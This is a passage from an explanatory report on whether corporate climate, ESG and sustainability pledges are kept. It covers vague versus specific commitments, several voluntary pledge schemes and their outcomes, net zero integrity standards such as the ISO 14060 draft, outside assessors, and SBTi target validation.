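A specific sentence can also describe a tiny cut in emissions. If the furniture maker reports that new lighting in 14 shops saved 60 tonnes last year, the sentence would lower the company's cheap talk index because it includes a place, a number and a date. But 60 tonnes is less than a hundredth of one percent of the company's million tonnes, and the index gives the sentence the same weight as a plan to halve the emissions of every factory.

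Specific promises may not last. The 320 companies whose 2020 targets disappeared had all given CDP a target with a date, and an index based on a single year's report would not show this disappearance.

Companies could also learn to write reports that score well on the classifier. Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek warn that organisations could use tools like these to evade detection or to make their messages appear compliant. Adding details to a report is much cheaper than replacing a furnace, so the index would probably become less informative if investors or regulators started using it to judge companies.

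### Is some vagueness useful?

Companies may be vague out of legal caution, since one that promises a 50% cut may be sued if it achieves 40%. Capetz and colleagues argue that companies making genuine claims often use cautious language to avoid promising too much. In a formula they fitted to ten paragraphs labelled by experts, hedging words lowered the estimated risk of greenwashing almost as much as specific language did. But ten paragraphs is a very small sample, and the hedging words came from a ChatGPT list that the researchers acknowledge is rather broad.

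Legal caution is also a better argument for naming conditions that outsiders can check than for leaving out numbers.

Another defence is that vague promises help to build coalitions. A board that can't agree on a 40% cut may agree to "play its part", and an initiative with loose requirements can attract companies that would refuse strict ones. Pressure from other members might then lead them to commit to more. The higher index among TCFD supporters fits an initiative that is easy to join, but it is less clear whether supporters then become more specific. With financial controls included, the index was 3.9 points higher than other companies' for those supporting the TCFD in the same year, and 2.5 points higher for those that had supported it the year before. This could be a small improvement, but supporters were still vaguer than other companies, and one year is a short time for a company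 to change its plans.

The companies that Climate Action 100+ investors pressed directly wrote more specifically, which is some evidence against this defence. However, investors chose these companies because they were large emitters, and Hassani and colleagues found that large emitters write more specifically anyway, so some of the difference may have existed before the investors got involved.

The strongest argument for vagueness is that companies need room to learn. A company that has never measured its suppliers' emissions can't set a sensible target for them, and any number it picks may be too easy or impossible. Hassani and colleagues found a group of companies that had climate targets but gave little detail about them. They suggest that some of these companies may have announced a long-term goal before working out how to reach it.

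Cheap talk increased between 2010 and 2020, whereas commitments should have become more specific as companies gained experience if vagueness were only a stage. Some of the increase could come from companies writing about climate change for the first time, which will probably have little detail to offer. The rapid growth of commitments at financial companies fits this explanation. To find out whether vagueness is a stage, researchers would need to track how many companies that started with vague pledges later replaced them with specific ones.

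Companies can also learn without being vague, as the utility AEP did when it started with a small but exact target and raised it later. Outsiders can compare the old and new numbers, which they can't do when a company reinterprets a pledge like "we aim to be carbon neutral."

A company that doesn't yet know enough to set a target can still be specific about its plans. The furniture maker could write, "We do not have reliable data from our sawmills. We will publish a first estimate of their emissions in 2027 and set a target in 2028." The company would not be promising to cut emissions, but readers would know in 2028 whether it had done what it said.

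## Were other sustainability and ESG pledges kept?

Companies also make promises about workers, forests, packaging and farm animals. Few of these include the base years and tonnages used in emissions targets. Some specify no outcome, but a shopper could check some egg pledges by reading the carton.

### The Business Roundtable's promise to stakeholders

The Business Roundtable is a lobbying group of chief executives of large American companies. In 1997 it said a company's main purpose was to earn money for its owners. In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a new statement. They declared a "fundamental commitment to all of our stakeholders", meaning customers, employees, suppliers, communities and shareholders, and promised to "deliver value to all of them".

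The statement has no number, date or measure, and no rule for resolving conflicts, such as when a pay rise for warehouse staff would reduce the dividend. Dammann and Lawrence (2024) recount in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* that some people saw the statement as a real shift, while others called it cheap talk and worried that chief executives would use it to benefit themselves. Luca Enriques, a law professor at Oxford, called the promise "too generic to actually benefit stakeholders", according to Fortune (2021).

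Nobody can measure directly whether companies kept a promise like this, so researchers looked for indirect evidence. The legal scholars Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) reasoned that a real change of purpose would show up in company documents, and they examined those of more than a hundred signatories. Two years later, most of the companies' governance guidelines still put shareholders first. When shareholders proposed steps to put the statement into practice, most of the companies replied that signing it required no changes.

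That reply is also the signatories' main defence. If a company already treats its workers and suppliers well, it has no reason to rewrite its bylaws. The Roundtable has stood by the statement. Its chief executive defended stakeholder capitalism in Fortune in August 2021, and a year later the group published a post to reinforce the statement. But in a Fortune newsletter (2022), a writer who admired the original said the group seemed to have "lost its environmental enthusiasm".

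Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023) tested this defence in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* by examining the companies' conduct instead of their documents. They found no evidence that signatories followed the practices in the statement. Signatories broke environmental and labour rules more often than other companies in their industries. *An assessment of the business roundtable's corporation purpose redefinition* found very limited gains for stakeholders after 2019, while executive pay rose significantly.

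Glambosky, Jory and Ngo (2023) are more favourable in *Stock market response to the statement on the purpose of a corporation*, which they present as a vindication of stakeholder theory. But share prices on the day of an announcement reflect what investors expect, and cannot show whether suppliers or workers later benefited. The critics' evidence is also open to dispute, because the statement sets no measure of success. Researchers had to choose their own, and signatories can always say the researchers chose the wrong one.

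### Investors who signed the UN principles

The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) began in 2006 with United Nations backing. Signatories promise to incorporate ESG issues into their investment analysis and decisions. By the end of 2021, they managed more than $120 trillion, according to *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues, 2022).

The word "incorporate" is vague. A fund manager who reads about a mining company's accidents and buys the shares anyway has arguably kept the promise. Researchers therefore averaged the ESG scores that rating agencies give to the companies an investor owns, weighted by the amount invested in each. For example, a fund with 60% of its money in a company that scores 70 and 40% in one that scores 40 has a score of 58. If the promise changes what the fund does, this average should rise, either because the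 fund buys higher-scoring companies or because it persuades the ones it owns to improve.

*Analyzing Active Managers' Commitment to ESG* (Kim and Yoon, 2021) found that active mutual funds' ESG scores did not rise on average after the funds signed the UN Principles for Responsible Investment. It also found no evidence that the funds bought high-scoring shares or sold low-scoring ones. Signing still attracted customers' money. ThinkAdvisor (2020) reported an early estimate by Kim and Yoon that signatories' inflows were 4.3% a quarter for six quarters. At that rate, ignoring investment returns, a $1 billion fund would grow by almost $290 million.

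Gibson Brandon and colleagues found that institutional investors outside the United States who were signatories had better scores than non-signatories. American signatories had similar scores at best, and worse ones if they had recently underperformed, sold to retail clients or joined late. American signatories also did not improve the scores of companies after investing in them. This suggests that some American investors signed mainly to attract customers. The better scores elsewhere could be a selection effect.

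Investors can influence companies if they use their votes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Analyzing ESG Follow-Through of Pension Funds* that the ownership and voting of South Korea's National Pension Service improved the ESG performance of the companies it invested in, without harming returns.

### Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code

Responsible Care has the longest record of any of these promises. Canadian chemical companies started it in 1985, the year after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The American industry association adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Members promised continuous improvement in areas such as pollution prevention and plant safety, but the code set no emissions levels or deadlines. At first it also had no outside audits or explicit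 penalties.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care code in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions that American factories had to report to the Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 to 1996, and compared each factory with the norm for its size and industry. Members of the programme improved more slowly than non-members.

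A likely reason is that members could use the industry's badge without paying for cleaner equipment, because outsiders could not tell which members had paid. Such a badge is worth most to the companies with the worst records. Lenox and Jennifer Nash later compared four industry programmes and found that those without real penalties tended to attract the more polluting companies.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated in 2013 that, between 1988 and 2001, the programme raised pollution at members' plants by about 16% relative to similar plants, with each chemical weighted by how harmful it was. They also found that the programme cut accidents by roughly two thirds. Companies may have had more reason to follow the safety rules than the pollution ones, because an explosion wrecks their own plant and makes the news, while steady toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

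The American association responded to criticism by requiring outside certification from 2005. Auditors check a company's management system, meaning its procedures, plans and records, so a company can pass even if its emissions are rising. Both of these pollution studies use data from before 2005, so they cannot show whether certification improved the code's performance.

### Zero deforestation by 2020

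In 2010 the Consumer Goods Forum, which represents many of the world's largest consumer brands and retailers, promised to mobilise its members' resources to help achieve zero net deforestation by 2020. The promise had a deadline and a measurable target, but two of its words weakened it. "Net" allows a company to offset cleared forest with new trees. If soy farmers clear 1,000 hectares of rainforest and the company pays to plant 1,000 hectares of saplings, net deforestation is zero. "Help" makes the goal a shared one, so no single member can fail it. The companies and financial institutions that signed the New York Declaration on Forests in 2014 similarly promised to "support and help meet" the private-sector goal, according to the environmental research group Global Canopy (2019).

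Consumer Goods Forum members missed their deforestation goal. Supply Chain Dive reported that CDP studied 22 companies and found that none could fully trace its palm oil, soy or cattle. Greenpeace asked consumer goods companies to show that their sourcing was free of deforestation, and none could, according to Global Canopy's *Consumer Goods Forum will not achieve deforestation goal*. Some did not know where their raw materials came from, and others still bought from suppliers linked to forest clearance. Global Canopy also ranks 500 companies with a large influence on deforestation, 74 of which were Forum members, and checks whether they have turned the Forum's resolution into their own policies.

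Nobody can calculate a fulfilment rate from this, because a company that cannot trace its soy cannot show that it kept its promise, and outsiders cannot easily show that it broke it. CDP found that Danone, Nestlé, Unilever and L'Oréal had done the most to reduce their risk, while Kraft Heinz and Tyson Foods were among the most exposed.

In September 2020 prominent members launched the Forest Positive Coalition of Action. FoodNavigator's *Food giants launch new deforestation pledge after missing 2020 objectives* (2020) quoted the explanation that the earlier approach "was not agile enough". The coalition planned a roadmap for each commodity. Environmentalists told Taylor (2020) that the coalition would have to reduce deforestation across whole supply chains, because otherwise a supplier could sell deforestation-free palm oil to a famous brand while clearing forest to serve other buyers.

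### Plastic packaging by 2025

The plastics commitments had better data. In 2018 the Ellen MacArthur Foundation, a British charity that promotes reuse and recycling, launched the Global Commitment with the UN Environment Programme. Companies that together make or use a fifth of the world's plastic packaging signed. They promised that by 2025 all their plastic packaging would be reusable, recyclable or compostable. They also promised to use more recycled and less virgin (newly made) plastic, to eliminate "problematic or unnecessary" packaging, and to "take action" towards reuse "where relevant". According to Trellis, signatories chose their own measures for everything except the first promise.

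Companies could easily keep the reuse promise without changing much. The Ellen MacArthur Foundation's *The Global Commitment 2024 Progress Report* (2024) records that 64% of brands, retailers and packaging producers had launched reuse pilots since 2020. But the reusable share of brands' and retailers' plastic packaging fell from 1.6% in 2019 to 1.3% in 2023.

Progress on the 100% promise partly depended on definitions. The foundation counts packaging as recyclable only if people actually recycle it on a large scale, which is a stricter test than whether its design allows recycling. In 2023 the share of packaging that was reusable, recyclable or compostable rose by about four percentage points to 70%, mostly because the foundation reclassified polypropylene pots and tubs as recyclable. The change was reasonable because the foundation had evidence that more of them were being recycled, but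 it meant a company could improve its figure without changing its packaging.

By 2023, 60% of signatories had cut their virgin plastic since 2018, but only 32% of those with a reduction target had met it or were on track. The next year's figures for ten large companies, which Recycling Today reported, show how much this depends on the target:

| Company | Promised cut in virgin plastic by 2025 | Change by 2024 | Met the target early? |
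|---|---|---|---|
| Unilever | 50% | −23% | No |
| Nestlé | 33% | −21% | No |
| L'Oréal | 33% | −21% | No |
| SC Johnson | 30% | −33% | Yes |
| Mars | 25% | +1% | No |
| Coca-Cola | 20% | +10% | No |
| FrieslandCampina | 7% | −28% | Yes |
| Essity | 5% | −20% | Yes |
| Diageo | 5% | −16% | Yes |
| Mondelez | 5% | −5% | Yes |

Four of the five early successes had promised cuts of 7% or less. Unilever missed its target by a wide margin but cut a far larger share of its virgin plastic than Mondelez, which met its target. Diageo also beat its 40% target for recycled content, reaching 43%, but that target covered only one type of bottle, which made up about half of its plastic. Unilever says it reached its 25% target for recycled content in 2025.

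Signatories did better than the market. Between 2018 and 2024, brands and retailers that had signed raised the recycled share of their plastic packaging from 4.6% to 15.9%, while the share across the global market rose from 3.4% to 4.2%, according to Packaging Dive (2025). Their virgin plastic use fell by 6% while the market's rose by 13%. Some of this difference probably reflects which companies chose to sign. The foundation also runs the commitment it evaluates.

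Some companies have retreated from their pledges. Coca-Cola promised in 1990 to put 25% recycled plastic in its bottles, cut the goal to 10%, missed that, then promised 25% again by 2015 and missed that too, according to Fortune (2021). It later aimed for 50% recycled material in its packaging by 2030, but has since replaced this with 35% or more by 2035, according to Bloomberg Law's *Corporate Recycling Efforts Lag as UN Seeks Treaty on Plastic* (2025). Dezeen's *Coca‑Cola accused of abandoning reusable-packaging target* reports that the company promised in 2022 to sell a quarter of its drinks in refillable or returnable packaging by 2030, but left the promise out of its next list of goals. The US Plastics Pact, a group of about 80 companies, moved its 2025 deadlines to 2030, according to Trellis.

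The foundation closed the 2025 phase with a report in December 2026. Rachal (2026), in *EMF evolves its approach to collective plastic reduction*, writes that recycled content was still rising and virgin plastic use still falling. In the phase that runs to 2030, brands and retailers share the main goal of cutting virgin plastic but set their own targets. This may keep more companies reporting, but it also makes it easier for them to choose a target like Mondelez's.

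### Cage-free eggs

Promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens have a better record. From about 2015, animal advocacy groups persuaded hundreds of food companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs by a set year, often 2025. The groups usually asked a company in private first and, if it refused, organised protests and advertisements against it until it signed.

Outsiders can check a cage-free egg pledge with one number, the percentage of a company's eggs that come from cage-free hens. "Cage-free" also has a fairly clear meaning, although it doesn't mean the hens go outdoors. The Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition of animal groups that tracks the pledges, reported in 2024 that companies had fulfilled about nine in ten of those that had come due.

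That figure probably overstates somewhat how well companies kept their pledges. The alliance's members ran many of the campaigns, and they count a small café chain's pledge the same as a supermarket giant's. The number of hens provides a separate check. In the United States, the share of laying hens kept cage-free rose from under a tenth in 2015 to about 40% in 2024, a large increase but well short of what American companies would have needed to keep all their promises due in 2025. Part of the rise came from laws in California and Massachusetts that banned the sale of eggs from caged hens.

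McDonald's promised in 2015 to switch its American restaurants to cage-free eggs within ten years, and finished about two years early. Walmart's 2025 goal for cage-free eggs depended on "available supply, affordability and customer demand", and the company later acknowledged that it would miss the goal. The conditional wording may have contributed to the different outcomes, but so did the type of business, because McDonald's chooses the eggs it serves while Walmart's customers can buy cheaper ones.

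### What differed between the pledges?

| Pledge | What outsiders could count | Deadline | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Roundtable statement | Nothing specified | None | Academics, afterwards | No evidence of a change in practice |
| PRI | Nothing specified, so researchers used ESG scores | None | Academics, afterwards | No average improvement among American funds |
| Responsible Care | Toxic emissions, though the code set no level | None | Outside auditors from 2005 | Slower improvement than non-members before certification |
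| Zero net deforestation | Forest area, if companies could trace their suppliers | 2020 | CDP, Global Canopy and Greenpeace | Missed |
| Plastic packaging | Tonnes of plastic and recycled share | 2025 | The Ellen MacArthur Foundation | 32% had met or were on track for virgin plastic targets in 2023 |
| Cage-free eggs | Share of eggs | Often 2025 | The groups that campaigned for the pledges | About nine in ten of those due by the 2024 count |

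Pledges without a countable outcome or a deadline had the weakest results, which fits what researchers found about vague climate pledges. But the plastics commitment had numerical targets, a deadline and yearly public reports on each company, and most signatories still fell behind. Precise terms make it easier to see when companies fail, but they don't make success likely. By comparison, 61% of companies with emissions targets for 2020 reported meeting them, though some of those targets were probably easy.

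Cage-free egg pledges were also easier to keep. Farmers already sold cage-free eggs when the companies made their promises, so a restaurant chain could keep its pledge by changing its orders and paying somewhat more. A drinks company cannot use 25% recycled plastic unless somebody collects and sorts enough old bottles, and a chocolate maker cannot stop buying from cleared land until it knows which farms grow its cocoa. Campaigners may also have chosen eggs partly because companies could afford to give in. The high fulfilment rate is therefore not purely due to the campaigning or the wording of the pledges.

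Animal groups' campaigns targeted companies that had refused to make a pledge as well as those that were late in keeping one, so refusing no longer protected a company. The Ellen MacArthur Foundation, by contrast, complained that its signatories faced the closest scrutiny, while the other 80% of the plastic packaging market stayed largely out of the public eye and performed worse on average. In that situation, a cautious company is safer not signing.

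## Can integrity standards fix undefined terms such as net zero?

"Net zero" once had a fairly exact meaning. Around 2009, climate scientists showed that warming depends on the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so the planet keeps warming until emissions and removals balance. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, concluded that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require reaching that balance around mid-century.

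Unlike the planet, a company has suppliers and can buy credits from others, so it has to decide which emissions count as its own and how it may balance them. Suppose companies A, B and C each emit 100,000 tonnes a year in scopes 1 and 2 and 900,000 in scope 3, as the furniture maker does, and all promise net zero by 2050. A covers only scopes 1 and 2, cuts nothing and buys 100,000 credits a year. B also covers only scopes 1 and 2, but cuts them by 90% and pays to remove the other 10,000 tonnes from the air. C does what B does, but for all three scopes. Each company could say it had kept its promise, although A would still emit a million tonnes a year, B 910,000 and C 100,000.

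The labels vary too. Straub and colleagues count nine of them as "net zero or similar", including "climate neutral", "climate positive" and "carbon negative".

### What the standard-setters ask for

In 2022, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up an expert group, chaired by former Canadian environment minister Catherine McKenna, to address confusion over terms such as net zero. Its report, *Integrity Matters*, published that November, says that a company's targets should cover its whole value chain and all greenhouse gases, and that carbon credits cannot count towards its interim cuts. It also says that a company cannot claim to be net zero while it builds or invests in new fossil fuel supply, or lobbies against ambitious climate policy. The group could only advise, so companies did not have to follow its recommendations.

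Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign that began in 2020, has somewhat more influence because organisations must accept its criteria to join. Under the 2022 version, members must promise to reach net zero by 2050 at the latest and set a 2030 target that reflects their fair share of halving global emissions. They have a year to publish a plan and bring their lobbying into line with it.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published net zero guidelines with similar recommendations in the same month as *Integrity Matters*. ISO has since been turning them into a standard with requirements, ISO 14060. ISO (2026) released the draft in June, after almost two years of negotiations among hundreds of experts, and its national members had until 9 September to vote on it. *ISO 14060*, a guide to the draft by the consultancy Verco, gives an expected publication date of around May 2027.

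The Voluntary Carbon Markets Integrity Initiative (VCMI), a non-profit, deals with the narrower problem of what companies may claim when they buy credits. Under its 2023 code, a company must first publish its emissions, set a validated near-term target, show that it is on track and state that its lobbying supports the Paris Agreement. It can then make a "silver" claim if it buys credits for at least 10% of its remaining emissions, "gold" for at least 50% and "platinum" for at least 100%. If the furniture maker still emitted a million tonnes, it would need 100,000 credits for silver. Its reported emissions would stay at a million tonnes, because the credits are a contribution on top of its own cuts.

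| | UN expert group (2022) | Race to Zero (2022) | ISO draft standard (2026) | VCMI (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 3 | Targets cover the full value chain | Targets cover all three scopes | All of it in the net zero target, but only "significant" emissions in interim targets | In the published emissions, and in the target where validation rules require it |
| Interim targets | First for 2025, then every five years | A 2030 target | First within five years, later ones at most ten years apart | A near-term target, with evidence of progress |
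| Residual emissions | Permanent removals must balance them | Only what is not feasible to eliminate | What remains after all technically and economically feasible cuts | No definition |
| Offsets | Cannot count towards interim cuts | Members must say which credits they use and why | Cannot count towards targets, but may help a company keep a claim after missing one | Extra to the company's own cuts |
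| Fossil fuel expansion | No new supply | General phase-out of unabated fossil fuels | Companies set their own targets for moving away from fossil fuels | No rule |
| Lobbying | None against ambitious climate policy, including through trade associations | In line with the campaign's goals within a year | In line with the company's targets | Must support the Paris Agreement |
| Reporting | Yearly, with outside verification | Yearly | Yearly, though the company may do the checking itself | Yearly, with outside assurance of the claim |

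These documents agree on many points. *Governing Net Zero* (Becker, McGivern and colleagues, 2024) compared 37 standards and guides on almost 60 questions and found much more agreement than a similar study had two years earlier. It had become standard to recommend a 2050 date, interim targets, scope 3 coverage and separate accounting for credits. But some of the questions came from *Integrity Matters*, so the study partly measured how closely other guides resembled that report. The British Standards Institution, which paid for the study, also co-leads the work on ISO's standard.

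The study also found that many of the guides left important terms vague. They said companies should offset only residual emissions but defined "residual" poorly, though many capped it at 5–10% of total emissions. They were unclear about which scope 3 sources were "relevant" and how a company should choose its base year.

### How the ISO draft fills the gaps

ISO's 2022 guidelines defined residual emissions as those that remain after an organisation has taken "all possible actions" to cut them. Its draft standard, *Net zero aligned organizations* (2026), defines them as those that remain after "all technically and economically feasible activities". The new wording is looser but more usable. An organisation can always cut its last tonne of emissions by closing, so nobody could have applied the old definition literally.

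The draft also requires a company to publish a feasibility analysis if it expects more residual emissions than its chosen pathway allows. The company can argue on technical grounds by comparing the cost of further cuts with the cost of durably removing the same emissions. Suppose that new drying kilns would save the furniture maker 20,000 tonnes a year at €300 a tonne, while durable removals cost €200 a tonne. The company could argue that the kilns are not feasible and call the 20,000 tonnes residual. If removals became cheaper, more of its emissions would qualify as residual. The draft also lets a company argue that it cannot afford the cuts, with evidence such as an income statement showing losses. Outsiders could at least read and dispute these arguments, which they cannot do with an unexplained figure.

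For scope 3, companies choose their own thresholds for "significant" emissions, based mainly on the size of the emissions and the company's influence over them. If the furniture maker decided that it had little influence over its customers' discarded furniture, it could leave those 100,000 tonnes of emissions out of its interim targets, unless there was a secondary reason to include them, such as guidance for its industry. It would have to publish the excluded share (11% of its scope 3 emissions), justify the exclusion and plan some other action on those emissions.

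Other parts of the draft are stricter than current practice. Long-term targets for electricity must use location-based figures, so the furniture maker's cheap certificates could help with its 2030 target but not with net zero. Companies other than financial institutions cannot use targets per euro of revenue, and the base year must reflect normal business. Removals that balance residual emissions must last at least 100 years, according to Verco, which rules out most cheap forest credits.

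The standard's weakest part is verification. ISO promotes the standard as "independently verifiable", but the draft lets the company itself, a business partner or an outside body do the checking. The draft describes outside checks as more credible but does not require them.

ISO will also have separate standards for "carbon neutral" and "net zero", two claims that the public may not tell apart. The existing ISO 14068-1 lets organisations call themselves carbon neutral by offsetting their footprint with credits, which would not count as net zero under ISO 14060. ISO plans to publish a document that explains the difference.

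### What outside assessors find

The Net Zero Tracker uses volunteers and automated web searches to collect public information on about 2,000 large listed companies, along with countries, regions and cities. It records whether each net zero target has features such as formal adoption, a date of 2050 or earlier, an interim target, a published plan, yearly progress reports, coverage of all greenhouse gases and clear terms for using carbon credits. It does not check whether emissions fell.

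Net Zero Tracker reported in November 2026 that 11% of the 1,246 companies with net zero targets, or about 137, met all seven of its minimum criteria. Even that figure may be too high. Straub and colleagues listed an eighth criterion in 2025, coverage of all three scopes, but left it out of their charts of the "seven criteria". If the 11% figure also leaves it out, it could include the furniture maker with a target that ignored 90% of its emissions. The test on credits is also about clarity, so a company that plainly said it would offset 40% of its emissions might pass, even though it would be breaking the UN expert group's rule on interim cuts.

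The Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor examines far fewer companies in much more detail. NewClimate Institute produces it with Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group. Its four editions have covered 55 companies, 20 to 25 at a time. The researchers spend days comparing a company's sustainability reports, CDP answers and press releases. They look for emissions that the company's target leaves out, and for evidence that the company is changing its business to meet the target.

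NewClimate Institute's *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* (2025) rated 20 companies, five each in food, technology, fashion and cars. It rated none of them "high" or "reasonable" integrity, its two best ratings. H&M Group, Stellantis and Apple were among the few rated "moderate". No company has been rated "high" overall in any edition, though the shipping company Maersk was rated "reasonable" in the first.

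The two projects can disagree about the same company without either being wrong. The furniture maker could pass every test on the Tracker's list by publishing the right documents and still get a poor rating from the Monitor because its plan relies on burning wood waste and buying certificates.

### Are the assessors fair?

Companies have objected to the Monitor since its first edition in 2022, when Nestlé said that the researchers had misunderstood its approach and made significant errors. NewClimate Institute (2026) acknowledges the objections but says that some companies that dismissed the findings in public discussed them constructively in private. A former sustainability chief at a European train operator told the researchers that their advice had helped him persuade his managers to change how they bought renewable electricity, although the Monitor had never assessed his company. These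 accounts come from the Monitor's own team, so they are weak evidence of its influence.

Some objections to the ratings are reasonable. The assessors rely on what companies publish, so a company with a good plan and a poor report may get a low rating. The researchers themselves say that companies' freedom in presenting data makes it hard to judge which strategies are credible. The ratings also depend on contested views about climate policy. For example, NewClimate Institute treats biomass as a "false solution" for clothing factories, and it objects to food companies' reliance on land-based removals, which SBTi's rules for that sector allow. A company can therefore follow a recognised standard and still be marked down, and it may fairly complain that the two groups of experts should resolve their disagreement first.

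The Monitor's 20 companies are large multinationals in high-emitting or prominent industries, so they cannot represent thousands of others. When almost every company gets a low rating, the better ones get little credit. NewClimate Institute tries to make up for this by praising particular measures, such as General Motors' target for electric car sales and Danone's for methane from fresh milk.

The assessors are not entirely independent of each other either. NewClimate Institute and Oxford Net Zero, the research group that published *Governing Net Zero*, are two of the four organisations behind the Net Zero Tracker. Agreement among them is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement among unconnected assessors would be.

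But much of what the Monitor reports does not depend on its ratings. Readers can check a company's own documents to see whether its target leaves out scope 3 emissions or how many credits it plans to use. A company that disputes its "low" rating still has to explain why its target leaves out those emissions.

### Did the criteria change what companies wrote?

Company pledges have become more complete since the standard-setters published their criteria. Net Zero Tracker counted 45 companies that met its criteria in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and the 2026 share works out at about 137. (The 2025 report gives the 2024 share as 5%, although 45 of the 1,145 companies with targets is 4%.)

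The clearest change is in published plans. In 2025, 860 companies with net zero targets, or 69%, had published a plan for meeting them. A year later, about 970 had, or 78%. The number of companies with targets rose by only one over that year, so most of the increase must have come from companies that already had a target.

Companies most often meet the criteria that call for a document or a formal step. Straub and colleagues found that companies did relatively well on adopting targets formally, setting interim targets, and publishing plans and yearly reports. The companies did worse on covering all gases and the whole value chain, and on explaining how they would use credits. These criteria are harder to meet because they can make the target more expensive. Similarly, 27% of the companies planned to use carbon removals, but only 4% had set a separate target for removals.

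Companies also seem to copy the weaknesses of a standard along with its strengths. Among the 30 largest food and agriculture companies, vague commitments became rarer in the first half of 2025, as companies dropped them or replaced them with detailed ones. Heineken, Kraft Heinz and PepsiCo added detail to their long-term strategies, and more companies set the separate targets for farming and land that SBTi recommends. SBTi's guidance also allows companies to count land-based removals, and a rapidly growing number said they would, without saying how much. PepsiCo weakened its 2030 goals in the same year, so pledges can become more specific and less ambitious at the same time.

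It is hard to say how much of this improvement the criteria caused, because over the same period the European Union was introducing reporting rules and investors were asking for transition plans. Some of the improvement may also come from better searching, since the Tracker recruited more people to read documents, including in languages other than English. Among large private companies with net zero targets, the share with a published plan rose from 20% in April 2024 to 59% in 2025. But the project did not regularly update its data on private companies until 2025, so it may have found plans that already existed.

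A fairer test would compare pledges from before and after 2022. In July 2026 Net Zero Tracker released a dataset that goes back to 2015, which should help, but its first version covers only net zero targets. Yearly snapshots can also miss changes made between them. *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (Tatlow, 2026) describes companies that announce a target with great publicity and later quietly edit or narrow it, while the original pledge stays in place.

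### Strict definitions and wide participation

A strict definition of net zero excludes companies that cannot or will not meet it. Straub and colleagues recount that Shell and some other oil companies left an SBTi expert advisory group over draft rules that would have prohibited new fossil fuel exploration. Race to Zero had the same problem in 2022, when it told members not to back new coal projects. Large banks objected, partly because they feared antitrust claims, and within months the campaign replaced the wording with a more general phase-out.

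Whether a looser standard does more good than a strict one depends on how many companies adopt each and how much more those companies cut as a result. Suppose 100 companies adopt a strict standard and each cuts its emissions by 30,000 tonnes more than it otherwise would have, for a total of 3 million tonnes. If a loose standard led each company to cut only 2,000 extra tonnes, 1,000 companies would achieve 2 million, and it would take 1,500 to match the strict standard. Nobody has reliable figures for the extra cuts, so debate usually focuses on the number of members, which is easy to count and favours the loose standard.

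A loose standard can also do harm, as the Responsible Care badge did. If companies A and C could use the same net zero label, C would pay for deep emissions cuts and get no more recognition from customers than A would get for buying carbon credits.

One argument for wider standards is that some companies have less room to cut emissions. Under ISO's draft, start-ups in poorer countries may begin with a target per unit of product, and companies in emerging economies should get larger emissions budgets. These rules are lenient, but they specify who qualifies and for what, so they do not make the term vaguer. Similarly, a company that covers only its own operations could call its target "net zero for scopes 1 and 2". Much of the conflict between strictness and participation is about how ambitious targets must be, and a standard-setter can accept modest targets while requiring companies to describe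 them differently from demanding ones.

Some researchers would rely less on the general term "net zero". IIASA reports a proposal for net zero blueprints for each industry, and NewClimate Institute wants more companies to set targets like General Motors' electric car target. A reader can check such a target without knowing what "residual" means. However, the companies with the most expertise for writing each industry's rules also have the most to lose from strict ones.

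ISO and VCMI have instead divided their claims into levels. ISO's draft has four: net zero aspiration, transition plan, progress and achievement. Only companies that have cut their emissions to a residual level and balanced what remains can make the top claim. According to Verco, a company qualifies for the lowest, aspiration, once it has committed to net zero and is building its emissions inventory and transition plan. That is more than many companies with net zero pledges have done. But all four claims include the words "net zero", and a customer who sees "net zero aspiration" beside an ISO number on a chair company's website may not realise that it is the lowest level.

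## Does outside validation of targets lead to larger emissions cuts?

ISO's draft standard lets a company check its own net zero claim. SBTi has checked companies' targets against its own criteria since 2015, and lists only those that pass. By January 2023 more than 4,000 companies, worth over a third of the global stock market, had a validated target or had promised to set one, according to Sun and colleagues. Researchers can therefore compare companies whose targets passed an outside check with similar companies that never asked for one.

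### How SBTi validates a target

A company first signs a letter committing to set a science-based target, meaning one that fits the pace of cuts needed to limit global warming. It then has 24 months to develop and submit the target. SBTi's validation entity, SBTi Services, compares the target with published criteria, and SBTi lists it publicly if it passes. Bolton and Kacperczyk describe how the drug company Pfizer joined in 2015 and got two targets approved that year. Pfizer promised to cut its scope 1 and 2 emissions by 20% between 2012 and 2020, and by 60% between 2000 and 2050.

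SBTi's minimum pace for 1.5°C has been a cut of 4.2% of base-year emissions a year. At that pace, the furniture maker would have to cut its scope 1 and 2 emissions from 100,000 tonnes in 2025 to 58,000 by 2035. It would also need a scope 3 target, because scope 3 makes up more than 40% of its total emissions, but that target could leave out a third of scope 3, or 300,000 tonnes. Offsets would not count towards either target.

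Signing the letter is the easiest step in the process, and many companies went no further. SBTi ran the Business Ambition for 1.5°C campaign from 2019 to 2021 and gave companies that had promised net zero targets until 31 January 2024 to submit them. In March 2024 it marked the net zero commitments of 239 companies as removed, including those of Microsoft, Unilever, Walmart and Procter & Gamble. Most companies in the campaign set science-based targets, but far more set near-term targets than net zero ones. SBTi reported that scope 3 was the biggest barrier to setting a net zero target.

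Companies were removed for not submitting a target in time, whether or not their emissions were rising, and some of the 239 still had validated near-term targets. But anyone could look up which promises had lapsed, whereas the 320 companies whose 2020 targets disappeared from CDP's data are still anonymous.

SBTi did much less to follow up on promises once companies had submitted them. Under the old rules, companies had to report their emissions every year and review their targets at least every five years, but SBTi's *Landscape analysis* acknowledged that neither SBTi nor the GHG Protocol required an outside check of the emissions figures. Nobody verified companies' reported progress, and validation did not cover how they planned to reach their targets. The furniture maker could have a target validated in 2025 and miss it in 2035 without SBTi ever formally finding that it had failed.

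### Who pays, who governs and who objects

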